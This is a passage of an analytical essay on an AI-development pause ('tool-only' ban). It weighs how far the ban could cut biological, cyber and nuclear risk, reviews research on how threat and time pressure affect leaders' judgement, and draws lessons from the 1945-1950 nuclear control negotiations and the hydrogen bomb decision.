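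A highly capable predictor would also be hard to classify under the legal definition of a tool. It would resemble the oracle that Aguirre would allow developers to register, but if it were capable enough to be a superintelligence, a ban would cover it. Someone could make it autonomous by writing a program that repeatedly queried it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carried out that action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a more cautious use, in which a general predictor produces training data for narrow systems that have no knowledge of hacking or persuasion.

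### How far each risk could fall

The largest early gains are in reducing biological risk. If every lone attacker needed to order DNA and only 28% could get it, GovAI's baseline risk of 0.15% a year would fall to about 0.04%. Some attackers would find other sources, so a more reasonable guess is a reduction of a half to two-thirds by the early 2030s, if the United States, China and the European Union all enforce screening of DNA orders. Screening would do much less to reduce the risk from government weapons programmes or accidents in licensed laboratories. Within a few years, faster detection could limit the damage from those, but a broad stock of tested vaccines would probably take a decade or more.

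Cyber risk is likely to rise over the next few years, because attackers can use new tools immediately while hospitals and power companies take years to replace old equipment. It could then fall below today's level, perhaps within five to ten years, if the ban kept attackers from getting much more capable models.

Nuclear risk could fall by perhaps a fifth within ten years if governments used AI to prevent false alarms and kept people in charge of decisions. A larger reduction would need a treaty, and even the best verification tools would be of no use without arms-control talks.

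Together, these changes would help but would not bring existential security. Suppose the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the risk of a nuclear war that killed ten million people fell from 0.25% to 0.2%. A deliberation could then last 35 years instead of 23 before the total risk reached 10%. Over a century, the chance of at least one such disaster would still be 26%.

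Most of the best defences against biological, nuclear and cyber risks don't need superintelligence. Aguirre argues that people can use AI tools alone to create the beneficial technologies they expect from AGI, and this is largely true for these risks. Legislators can already require DNA screening, and a more intelligent machine would not persuade rival governments to sign a treaty they did not want. Superintelligence might still invent a treatment for every kind of virus or rewrite the world's software within a few years, whereas people with weaker tools would need decades.

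Automated research on AI safety is harder to reconcile with a tool-only rule. Forethought hopes this research could keep safety methods from falling behind as AI systems become more complex, and faster safety research would shorten the optimal wait. Narrow tools could run experiments and check proofs. But a system that replaced human researchers entirely would probably have to combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and it could also do the research the ban forbids.

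## How threat and time pressure affect judgement

People would be deciding about superintelligence while nuclear war and engineered pandemics remained possible, even with the best defences tool AI could provide. If danger makes people reason badly, they could reach worse conclusions than they would after achieving existential security. Most research concerns acute crises lasting days or weeks. It suggests that severe stress and short deadlines often narrow people's thinking, although the laboratory evidence is mixed and one famous finding has failed to replicate. A low risk spread over decades is more likely to lead to neglect than panic, so the main threat to judgement would come from occasional crises while they deliberate.

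### What makes a situation a crisis

Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defines a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's high-priority goals, allows little time to respond before the situation changes, and takes leaders by surprise. He treats threat, time and surprise as three scales, which give eight extreme combinations. Five of them matter most for a long deliberation:

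| Type of situation | Threat | Time | Expected? | How Hermann thinks governments decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High | Short | No | A few top leaders rely on little information and past cases, and tend to over- or under-react |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Yes | Leaders carry out a prepared plan with few changes |
| Innovative | High | Long | No | Officials search widely and are open to new ideas |
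| Deliberative | High | Long | Yes | Many agencies take part and bargain hard |
| Routinised | Low | Long | Yes | Lower officials follow precedent |

If leaders took the danger seriously, a tool-only period would begin as a deliberative situation. One of Hermann's examples of such a situation is the Soviet ultimatum of June 1961, which gave Western governments six months to withdraw their troops from Berlin. American officials and the Western allies each disagreed sharply among themselves, but they had time to argue. Extra time also has a drawback, because more groups can commit themselves to a position before the bargaining starts.

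Hermann offered these patterns as hypotheses. Decades later, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (*Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, 2014) studied 81 cases and found that how policymakers made decisions depended partly on how much urgency and surprise they perceived. Leaders who wrongly believe they have only days may therefore act as they would in a real emergency.

A later definition, in *Crisis Management* (2014), keeps threat and urgency but replaces surprise with uncertainty. It suits a tool-only period better, because governments could spend years expecting a ban to collapse and still face a crisis when it did.

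### Threat rigidity and groupthink

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argue that people, groups and organisations react to serious threats in a similar way. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, nearer the top. They fall back on the response they know best. This can work well for a fire crew facing a familiar kind of fire, but can be disastrous when the threat is new. For rival governments in a dispute over AI, the familiar responses would be secrecy and an arms race.

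Staw and colleagues based their thesis on existing research, not new experiments. A later test, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats affected organisations' actions as earlier research had predicted. But *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work and concluded that researchers had often departed from the theory's assumptions and still needed to clarify which threats cause rigidity. It is therefore unclear whether a small risk that lasts 30 years would cause it.

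Training can also reduce rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, which airlines use to teach junior crew to challenge a captain, and the methods of organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents.

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis described a related problem, groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. They come to believe that the group cannot fail, put pressure on dissenters and defer to an admired leader. Janis's best-known example is the Kennedy administration's decision to back the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He considered the same administration's handling of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis a model of how to avoid groupthink.

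In 1979 Philip Tetlock found that American leaders' public statements showed simpler reasoning in crises that Janis had classified as groupthink than in crises he had not. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports this result but cautions that researchers have since criticised Janis's model and reclassified some of the crises. Janis also knew how each crisis had ended, which made it easy to attribute the failures to groupthink. Inviting dissent is still sensible, but his cases cannot show how much harm groupthink does.

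### Scoring how leaders reason

Tetlock's comparison used integrative complexity, a measure of how people reason, regardless of what they conclude. Trained coders score paragraphs from speeches, letters or minutes from 1 to 7. A 1 means the speaker recognises only one legitimate point of view, and a 3 means the speaker recognises at least two but does not connect them. A 5 means the speaker connects them, for example through a trade-off, and a 7 means the speaker uses a general framework to explain how several such connections fit together.

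For example, someone who says only that a ban on superintelligence must never end would score 1. Adding that the ban delays medical cures could raise the score to 3, and asking how many years of delay a given gain in safety is worth could raise it to 5. Researchers usually average the scores of at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each person and period. Coders must reach a correlation of at least 0.85 with an expert's scores before they work alone.

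*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) found that leaders' messages were significantly less complex in crises that ended in war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax, but rose as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) found that United Nations speeches about the Middle East also became less complex in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

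Leaders' reasoning may become simpler before a war because they have already decided to fight. The change therefore doesn't show that stress simplified their thinking, or that simple thinking caused the war. Before surprise attacks, complexity falls among the attackers, who choose when to strike, but not among their victims. Leaders may also simplify their language on purpose to look firm. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock list five studies that compared public statements with private ones. Two found the difference this explanation predicts, and three did not.

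A high score for complex reasoning does not mean that a decision is good. At Munich in 1938, Neville Chamberlain's reasoning was much more complex than Hitler's, but Hitler outmanoeuvred him. Churchill's simple view of Nazi Germany was more accurate than Chamberlain's.

Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, examined American, British and Russian leaders and found that their reasoning was simpler in crises that began with violence but more complex in crises that threatened their country's existence or grave damage. Morrison's 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, links simpler reasoning to greater violence and more deaths. The dissertation relies on automated scoring, which Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, found faster than human scoring but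 too inaccurate to replace it for predicting how crises end. Even so, the finding about threats to a country's existence is a good reason to doubt that high stakes alone make leaders' reasoning simpler.

### Haste in 1914

In 1914, much of the time pressure came from military plans. Holsti's *The 1914 Case* (1965) analysed diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. It tested whether leaders paid more attention to time and the immediate future as stress increased, by comparing the last week of the crisis with the month before it.

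Leaders came to believe they had only one course of action, which Holsti attributes partly to rigid plans. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the Kaiser tried at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff replied that it was impossible to improvise the movement of a million men. The Kaiser and the Tsar each insisted that the other could still prevent the war.

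Some steps were almost accidental. When the Tsar approved a partial mobilisation, he added the Baltic fleet by hand, and none of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany.

In 1914, no country could launch a sudden attack that destroyed its enemies' ability to fight back, but leaders increasingly believed that their rivals could and would. Holsti concludes that leaders who are able to wait will do so only if they believe that waiting is advantageous and that their rivals believe this too. In a tool-only period, a government that thought its rival was about to break the ban might rush even if it could safely have waited months.

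Leaders in 1914 also misread one another. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that British and German reports exaggerated the desire for power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own. A related analysis, *War Motives*, scored messages between governments by subtracting references to friendly relations from references to power. Between the early and late stages of each crisis, the standardised score rose from −8.3 to 3.3 in 1914 but fell from 10.7 to −10.5 in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

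### Stress and fear in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of stress from everything else that happens in a crisis. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), a meta-analysis of many such experiments, found that stress impaired working memory, the ability to keep several facts in mind, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Both would matter in a debate with many competing considerations. Time limits have similar effects. According to Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, people who have to write quickly leave out qualifications and alternatives.

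Other studies looked at choices directly:

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does stress make people prefer money now to more money later? | 11 studies with 14 effects | No clear effect: −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.20 |
| Does stress change gambling choices? | 120 participants, each tested on two days | No effect |
| Do fear and anxiety reduce risk-taking? | 68 samples with 9,544 participants | Yes, with a correlation of 0.22 |

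*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) is evidence against the common belief that stress makes people short-sighted, but its interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect. The gambling study, *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016), created stress by having people keep a hand in icy water (the cold pressor test), which is very different from the stress of a possible nuclear war.

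The third result suggests that fear makes people somewhat more cautious, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. We also can't tell from it which choice frightened people would consider cautious. Someone afraid of superintelligence would want to keep the ban, while someone afraid of a rival's secret project might think ending it is safer.

Other research suggested that danger makes people more hostile to outsiders. Terror management theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die by defending their culture's values. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the rest do something neutral, such as watching television. All then rate an essay that praises or criticises their country. If reminders of death make people more nationalistic, decades of nuclear danger could make international agreement harder.

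The mortality salience effect has not replicated well. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues tested it in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a further set of failed replications.

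Defenders of terror management theory could answer that people's response to reminders of death depends on which social norm they have in mind, but the evidence for this is uncertain. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results and found an effect of 0.34, but estimates corrected for signs of selective publication ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. A *Registered Replication Report* from 22 laboratories, with 3,447 participants, supports only the weaker claim that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. This research therefore gives little reason to expect that awareness of existential risk alone will make people intolerant.

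### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. One of his first decisions was to use that time rather than let anyone hurry him.

Kennedy and a small group of advisers debated in secret for six days. At first most of them favoured an air strike. As they talked, they learned that the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and that an attack would kill Soviet soldiers and might provoke a response in Berlin. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on 22 October. The blockade put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, while giving him time to back down.

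The delay may have prevented a nuclear war. Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about, and might have used them if the Americans had followed an air strike with an invasion. Kennedy's advisers could not have discovered these weapons by debating for six days, but the debate led them away from the option that the weapons made most dangerous.

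Secrecy helped Kennedy consider alternatives without public demands for immediate action. He also stayed away from some early meetings so that advisers would speak more freely, a lesson from the Bay of Pigs. Scholars disagree about how well the group reasoned. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, cites two political scientists who regard the meetings as models of free discussion. He objects that after ten days of talks the advisers still disagreed about whether to attack, and that Kennedy acted behind their backs.

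The Cuban Missile Crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Guttieri, Suedfeld and Wallace found in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* that American leaders' thinking stayed moderately complex even at the most dangerous moments. Members of the inner circle thought in more complex ways as they weighed solutions, then in less complex ways as their options ran out. The Kennedy brothers, who knew about the private promise, did not show this decline. Two people are too few to prove anything, but leaders may think more clearly when they still have an acceptable way out.

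Restraint by junior officers also mattered. Katzenstein credits base commanders and submarine captains with stopping escalations that could have been catastrophic. Leaders in Washington and Moscow could not have prevented all of these, however well they reasoned. Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* records that Kennedy put the chance of disaster between one in three and even.

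The crisis is therefore a poor argument for deliberating under threat. Nathan, in *The Missile Crisis*, argues that it became a misleading model of foreign policy, partly because it seemed to confirm that leaders can manage crises. The useful lesson is the narrower one that leaders who have ten days to decide should not decide in one. People deciding about superintelligence could follow that advice, but they could not keep a debate secret for decades, and a decision on behalf of all humanity should not be secret.

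### Acute and chronic danger

Kennedy's estimate also shows how different an acute crisis is from a steady risk. Katzenstein cites the statistician Nate Silver's estimate that the risk of a large nuclear war is about 0.35% a year. At that rate, the cumulative chance of war would take about 116 years to reach one in three, the low end of Kennedy's range for a crisis that lasted 13 days.

People don't tend to feel a risk of 0.35% a year as an emergency, and politicians rarely worry about problems that will arrive after they leave office, such as future pension deficits. Hermann's scheme suggests that when leaders perceive a threat as low, expected and distant, they leave it to lower officials, who resist changes to established procedure. His examples include the yearly question of whether to admit Communist China to the United Nations. A tool-only period could move from his deliberative category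 to this routinised one just because nothing had gone wrong for ten years, even if the risk had not changed.

Katzenstein believes that the threat of nuclear weapons has come to be neglected, because memories of Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis are fading and leaders have largely forgotten their predecessors' advice to avoid major crises. During a deliberation about superintelligence, similar neglect might lead governments to stop paying for disease monitoring and inspections, and people might stop working on the question they had paused to answer.

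Making officials answer to the public would only partly help. In experiments, students reasoned in more complex ways when they expected to discuss their ideas with someone whose opinions they did not know. But people who have to justify themselves also procrastinate more and pass decisions on to others, according to Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock. In a tool-only period, a government could always postpone the decision about superintelligence by commissioning another study.

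Chronic danger can still damage reasoning when it is severe. Confederate general Robert E. Lee's integrative complexity fell from 4.6 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.5 at Spotsylvania in 1864, then recovered once he had decided to surrender. Complexity has also fallen during periods of acute stress across society, even among novelists and scientists who had no part in the decisions. A tool-only period that included a long war or a severe pandemic could therefore harm public debate as well as leaders' judgement.

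In practice, a low nuclear risk probably consists of long calm periods and a few dangerous weeks. If k is the number of serious crises a year and w is the chance that each leads to war, the annual hazard rate is

h = k · w

Suppose there is one crisis every 20 years on average, and each has a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war is then about 0.25% a year, the same as in the 2024 expert forecast. Over a 30-year wait, the chance of war is about 7%, but the chance of at least one crisis is 78%. People planning a long deliberation should therefore expect a frightening crisis to interrupt it, most likely without leading to war. They could do most of their thinking in calm years and agree beforehand not to change the rules on superintelligence during a crisis.

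### The agreements of 1963

Danger can also bring rivals together. Katzenstein argues that by the end of the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev feared an accidental war more than they feared each other. This does not fit the simplest version of threat rigidity, in which fear should have made both men fall back on familiar hostility.

The crisis had shown that messages between Moscow and Washington travelled too slowly. One of Khrushchev's most important letters had taken about 12 hours to reach Washington. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. In August, together with Britain, they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

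Fear was only one cause of the test ban. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and the public was worried about radioactive fallout. The talks had stalled over inspections, and the governments got around that dispute by leaving underground tests legal. Their fear seems to have made them more willing to accept a limited agreement that was already within reach.

The agreements did not end the arms race. Both countries continued testing underground, and France and China refused to sign. According to Katzenstein, the American arsenal grew from about 20,000 warheads in 1960 to 31,000 in 1967. A ban on superintelligence would require much more of governments than a hotline did, because they would have to give up a technology they expected to be decisive. It is more like the failed attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

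Counting on a near-disaster to produce cooperation would also be a mistake. The 1963 agreements exist because the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the chance of war was at least one in three. Governments would do better to draft limited agreements in calm years, so they can sign them quickly if a scare makes their rivals willing.

### What would create real time pressure

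The decision about superintelligence would not be urgent for most of a tool-only period, but several events could force leaders to act quickly:

| Event | Approximate time to decide | What could give leaders more time |
|---|---|---|
| An apparent missile attack | Minutes | A rule against launching on a warning alone |
| The theft or release of a dangerous AI model | Hours or days | Repair teams and backup systems that are already in place |
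| A fast-spreading engineered pathogen | Days or weeks | Early detection and stocks of protective equipment |
| A suspected secret attempt to build superintelligence | Days to months | Inspections and direct contact between governments |
| A computing limit that is losing its effect | Years | A process for lowering the limit before it fails |

A missile warning would leave no time to deliberate about AI. A stolen model or a pandemic would need a fast response, but governments could deal with either without deciding whether to build superintelligence.

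A suspected secret project would endanger the deliberation most, because it would combine high stakes, uncertainty and a rival's apparent bad faith. The time available to respond would depend on the size of the project. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 10,000 hidden chips would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in little more than a day, but would take about four months to reach 10^26. If a superintelligence needed at least 10^26 operations, a government that detected the project early would have weeks to demand an inspection before considering an attack.

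That time would be of little use if governments had plans as rigid as those of 1914. Military leaders might insist on bombing a data centre before its owner could move the chips. A government might also prepare to restart training as soon as it suspected cheating, and its rivals could mistake those preparations for a breach of the ban. Each side could fear that the other would gain a decisive lead by restarting first. Governments' plans should therefore include intermediate steps that leaders could take without committing themselves to an attack or a race, such as shutting down a suspected site under joint observation.

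Time pressure would also increase as algorithms improved. Suppose a secret project with a given number of chips would need three years to build a superintelligence. If the computing required fell by two-thirds each year, a project that started two years later with the same chips would need only four months.

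## Nuclear weapons deliberations, 1945 to 1950

Between 1945 and 1950, the American government deliberated twice about a catastrophic weapon that the Soviet Union was also developing. In 1946 it offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, but the two countries never agreed on who should give up an advantage first. In 1949 President Truman had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which scientists thought might take five years. He decided about four months after announcing the first Soviet atomic test, and nobody offered him a plan under which both countries would hold back.

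### A warning before Hiroshima

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, tried to start the discussion about nuclear weapons before anyone had used one. In *The Franck Report* (1945), they told the Secretary of War that the American monopoly could not last, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science since 1940 and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, almost certainly had uranium. They added that a larger stockpile would not make American cities safe, because a weaker enemy might be tempted to strike first.

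The scientists expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first American demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good forecast, as the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one (York 1975, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*).

Franck and colleagues suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries accepted effective controls. If agreement seemed unlikely, they saw even less reason to use the bomb early, since keeping it secret would delay the arms race. They acknowledged that if the bomb stayed secret, Americans might not pay for further research on a weapon they had never seen, and foreign governments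 that already suspected its existence would trust the United States less.

The scientists' report came too late. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee advising on the bomb concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan without warning. The scientists finished their report ten days later, and the committee reaffirmed its conclusion on 21 June. The public could not take part in the deliberations because the bomb was secret.

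### An authority to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 a committee led by the State Department official Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to design a system of international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the board, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The board worked for just over seven weeks. Its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, became the basis of American policy.

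The consultants' main difficulty was that most of the steps in producing nuclear fuel for power stations are also steps in making a bomb. Acheson's committee saw little hope in a treaty that outlawed weapons but left governments to run their own plants. Under the consultants' plan, an international authority would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while governments and companies kept control of safe research. Inspectors would not have to guess what a government intended to do with its plant, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would break the rules.

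A government could still seize a plant on its own territory. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the consultants thought the government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to attack with conventional weapons. Acheson therefore described the plan mainly as a warning device, which could not stop a government determined to cheat but would give other countries time to respond.

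The plan depended on knowing where the world's uranium was. After the negotiations, prospectors found uranium in places nobody had expected in 1946, which would have made secret mining harder to prevent.

### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to keep working under him, partly to stay free to criticise his policies. Baruch kept the international authority but weakened its ownership of mines to a vaguer "dominion". He also added punishments for violators and insisted that none of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto these punishments.

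Baruch's reason was lack of time. "To delay may be to die," he told the commission in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He warned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Acheson's group and the consultants had unanimously opposed adding sanctions, which they considered unworkable in the political conditions of 1946. The United States had supported the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter, because it did not want others to order American troops into battle. Removing the veto would probably have added little security, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would have meant war, and governments would have decided for themselves whether to fight, whatever the voting rules. But proposing it gave the Soviet Union a principled reason to object.

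### Inspection first or disarmament first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order of steps. He wanted an immediate treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months. Governments would work out the details of control separately.

| Proposal | First step | Later step | Main risk in between |
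|---|---|---|---|
| American | An international authority takes control, with inspectors free to travel | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stockpile | The Soviet Union reveals its mines and plants while the Americans keep their bombs |
| Soviet | Governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones | Governments agree on a system of control | The United States loses its bombs without being able to check for a Soviet programme |

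The American and Soviet governments each had a reasonable fear. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, while the Soviet Union still had large armies. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Truman told Baruch in July not to throw away "our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. Soviet negotiators asked what assurance they had that the Americans would ever destroy their bombs.

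American officials never gave a date for ending bomb production. The consultants had not wanted a timetable because they thought it would imply distrust of other countries. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, wanted detailed stages to protect Americans against a double-cross. They compromised on a general discussion that left the date open. Baruch promised only that production would stop once an adequate control system was working.

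Governments can often solve this kind of problem by taking small steps in turn, and the resolution that created the commission called for separate stages, each building confidence for the next. But while the United States could dismantle a few bombs at a time, a single thorough inspection might expose the whole Soviet programme. By 1947 the negotiators could not even agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans pointed out that the nuclear fuel in a dismantled bomb would still be dangerous, but the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons.

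### The votes and the time available

The American position won nearly every vote, but the votes did not bring agreement any closer. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the first result from the commission's headquarters, and Wu records the others.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | Commission's first report | 10 in favour; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
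| September 1947 | Commission's second report | 10 in favour, the Soviet Union against; Poland abstained |
| Summer 1948 | Security Council resolution approving the reports | Soviet veto |
| Autumn 1948 | General Assembly resolution on the majority plan | 40 in favour, 6 against, 4 abstentions |

The General Assembly's resolution was not binding, and it suspended the commission's work in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

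The commission had six and a half months between Baruch's speech and its first vote. The United Nations had told it to work with the "utmost despatch", and its report was due by the end of the year. The first Soviet bomb was a more important deadline, but the American negotiators did not know how close it was. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

Secrecy protected the American lead less than officials believed. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, cites a Soviet physicist who joined the atomic intelligence service just after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American documents. Meanwhile, the commission's scientific committee had to rely mainly on what the United States chose to publish, which its Soviet member complained was "limited and incomplete". Wu suggests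 that the Soviet negotiators may not have known how advanced their own country's programme was.

The American public could read and discuss the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which was an improvement on the deliberations of 1945. But the Soviet Union had no part in drafting the plan. The scientists who understood the plan best lost most of their influence when Baruch took over, and one of his deputies thought they were too inflexible for politics.

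### Whether agreement was ever possible

Historians disagree about whether better diplomacy could have succeeded. Wu criticises the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. She thinks the United States may have missed a chance to bargain, or at least to make the Soviet delegates explain their proposals, because Baruch was so certain about the veto. She cites the former State Department official Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought the attack on the veto looked to Moscow like an attack on the whole postwar settlement.

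The historian David Holloway is more doubtful. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), he examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Molotov had suggested it because the Americans were criticising the Soviet position for leaving out control. Holloway sees no sign in the cables that either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

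The Soviet cables are better evidence of what Stalin wanted than the public negotiations that earlier writers had to rely on. Stalin had started his bomb programme long before he heard an American offer, so Baruch's mistakes cannot explain it. A treaty that prevented the Soviet bomb was therefore very unlikely. Better diplomacy might still have produced a more modest agreement, such as one to exchange information or regularly inspect declared plants, but there is little evidence either way.

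### The hydrogen bomb report

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light atoms. Designers can make it larger by adding more of a cheap fuel.

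Lilienthal, who now chaired the American commission, sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Oppenheimer. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with one member away in Europe. It estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Theory could not settle whether a design would work, so someone would have to build and explode one.

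None of the advisers who attended supported an all-out effort. The same report recommended work on smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield and urgent studies of how to make more nuclear material, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. They objected to a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs because it would inevitably kill vast numbers of civilians. They also wanted the government to declassify enough information to explain its policy to the public.

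The committee split over whether American restraint should depend on what the Soviet Union did. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard president James Conant, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". They feared that it could become a weapon of genocide and that radioactivity from a few explosions could have global effects. They argued that the United States could set an example by holding back, which might limit war. If the Soviet Union went ahead anyway, they thought American atomic bombs would be adequate for retaliation.

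The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger moral language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". But they proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. Their proposal required less trust in Stalin than the majority's, because a Soviet test would reveal that he had broken the pledge and release the Americans from it.

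### Truman's four months

The commissioners backed Lilienthal's opposition to the weapon by three to two. Truman then asked for advice from Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Acheson, who was now Secretary of State. The three met only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so bitterly that Acheson preferred to negotiate with each separately. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, recounted these events in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

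Truman set the deadline himself because he wanted to decide before public opinion limited his choices. A senator had mentioned the weapon on television in November, and by mid-January newspapers were reporting the debate in some depth. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, his advisers gave him a two-page recommendation to go ahead. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he replied, "We have no choice." In March he secretly ordered an all-out programme.

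The Soviet test had created political pressure, but there was no technical reason to decide in January. Nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. The Americans did not discover a workable design until 1951, and they first tested one in November 1952.

Secrecy left even senior officials badly informed. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had trouble learning from the military how it would use the hydrogen bomb. Congress as a whole and the public had no part in the decision to develop it. The scientific advisers obeyed an order not to discuss their report, while supporters of the weapon lobbied the Pentagon and the White House.

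### The proposal that never reached the president

Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between building the hydrogen bomb and renouncing it alone, but that it was a mistake to give him only those two options. With a little more work, Fermi and Rabi's idea could have become a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union could both have continued theoretical research, and neither would have needed to admit inspectors, because equipment outside the Soviet Union had already detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949. The 1963 test ban relied on the same kind of remote detection for explosions in the atmosphere.

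Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the proposal. Bundy blames secrecy, narrow staff work and polarisation. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that exploring the weapon was unavoidable, but nine days later he signed a statement opposing it completely. Bundy suspects that Oppenheimer's disgust at the other side's lobbying made him less willing to look for a compromise. Oppenheimer had also warned Kennan that any arms-control plan weaker than the one proposed in 1946 would cause too much disagreement in Washington to be ready in time.

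A test ban had to come before the first successful test. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush privately urged Acheson to seek one, but by then Acheson would not try to change the plan. Bundy complains that neither government even raised the question with the other, though he does not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

### What waiting would have cost

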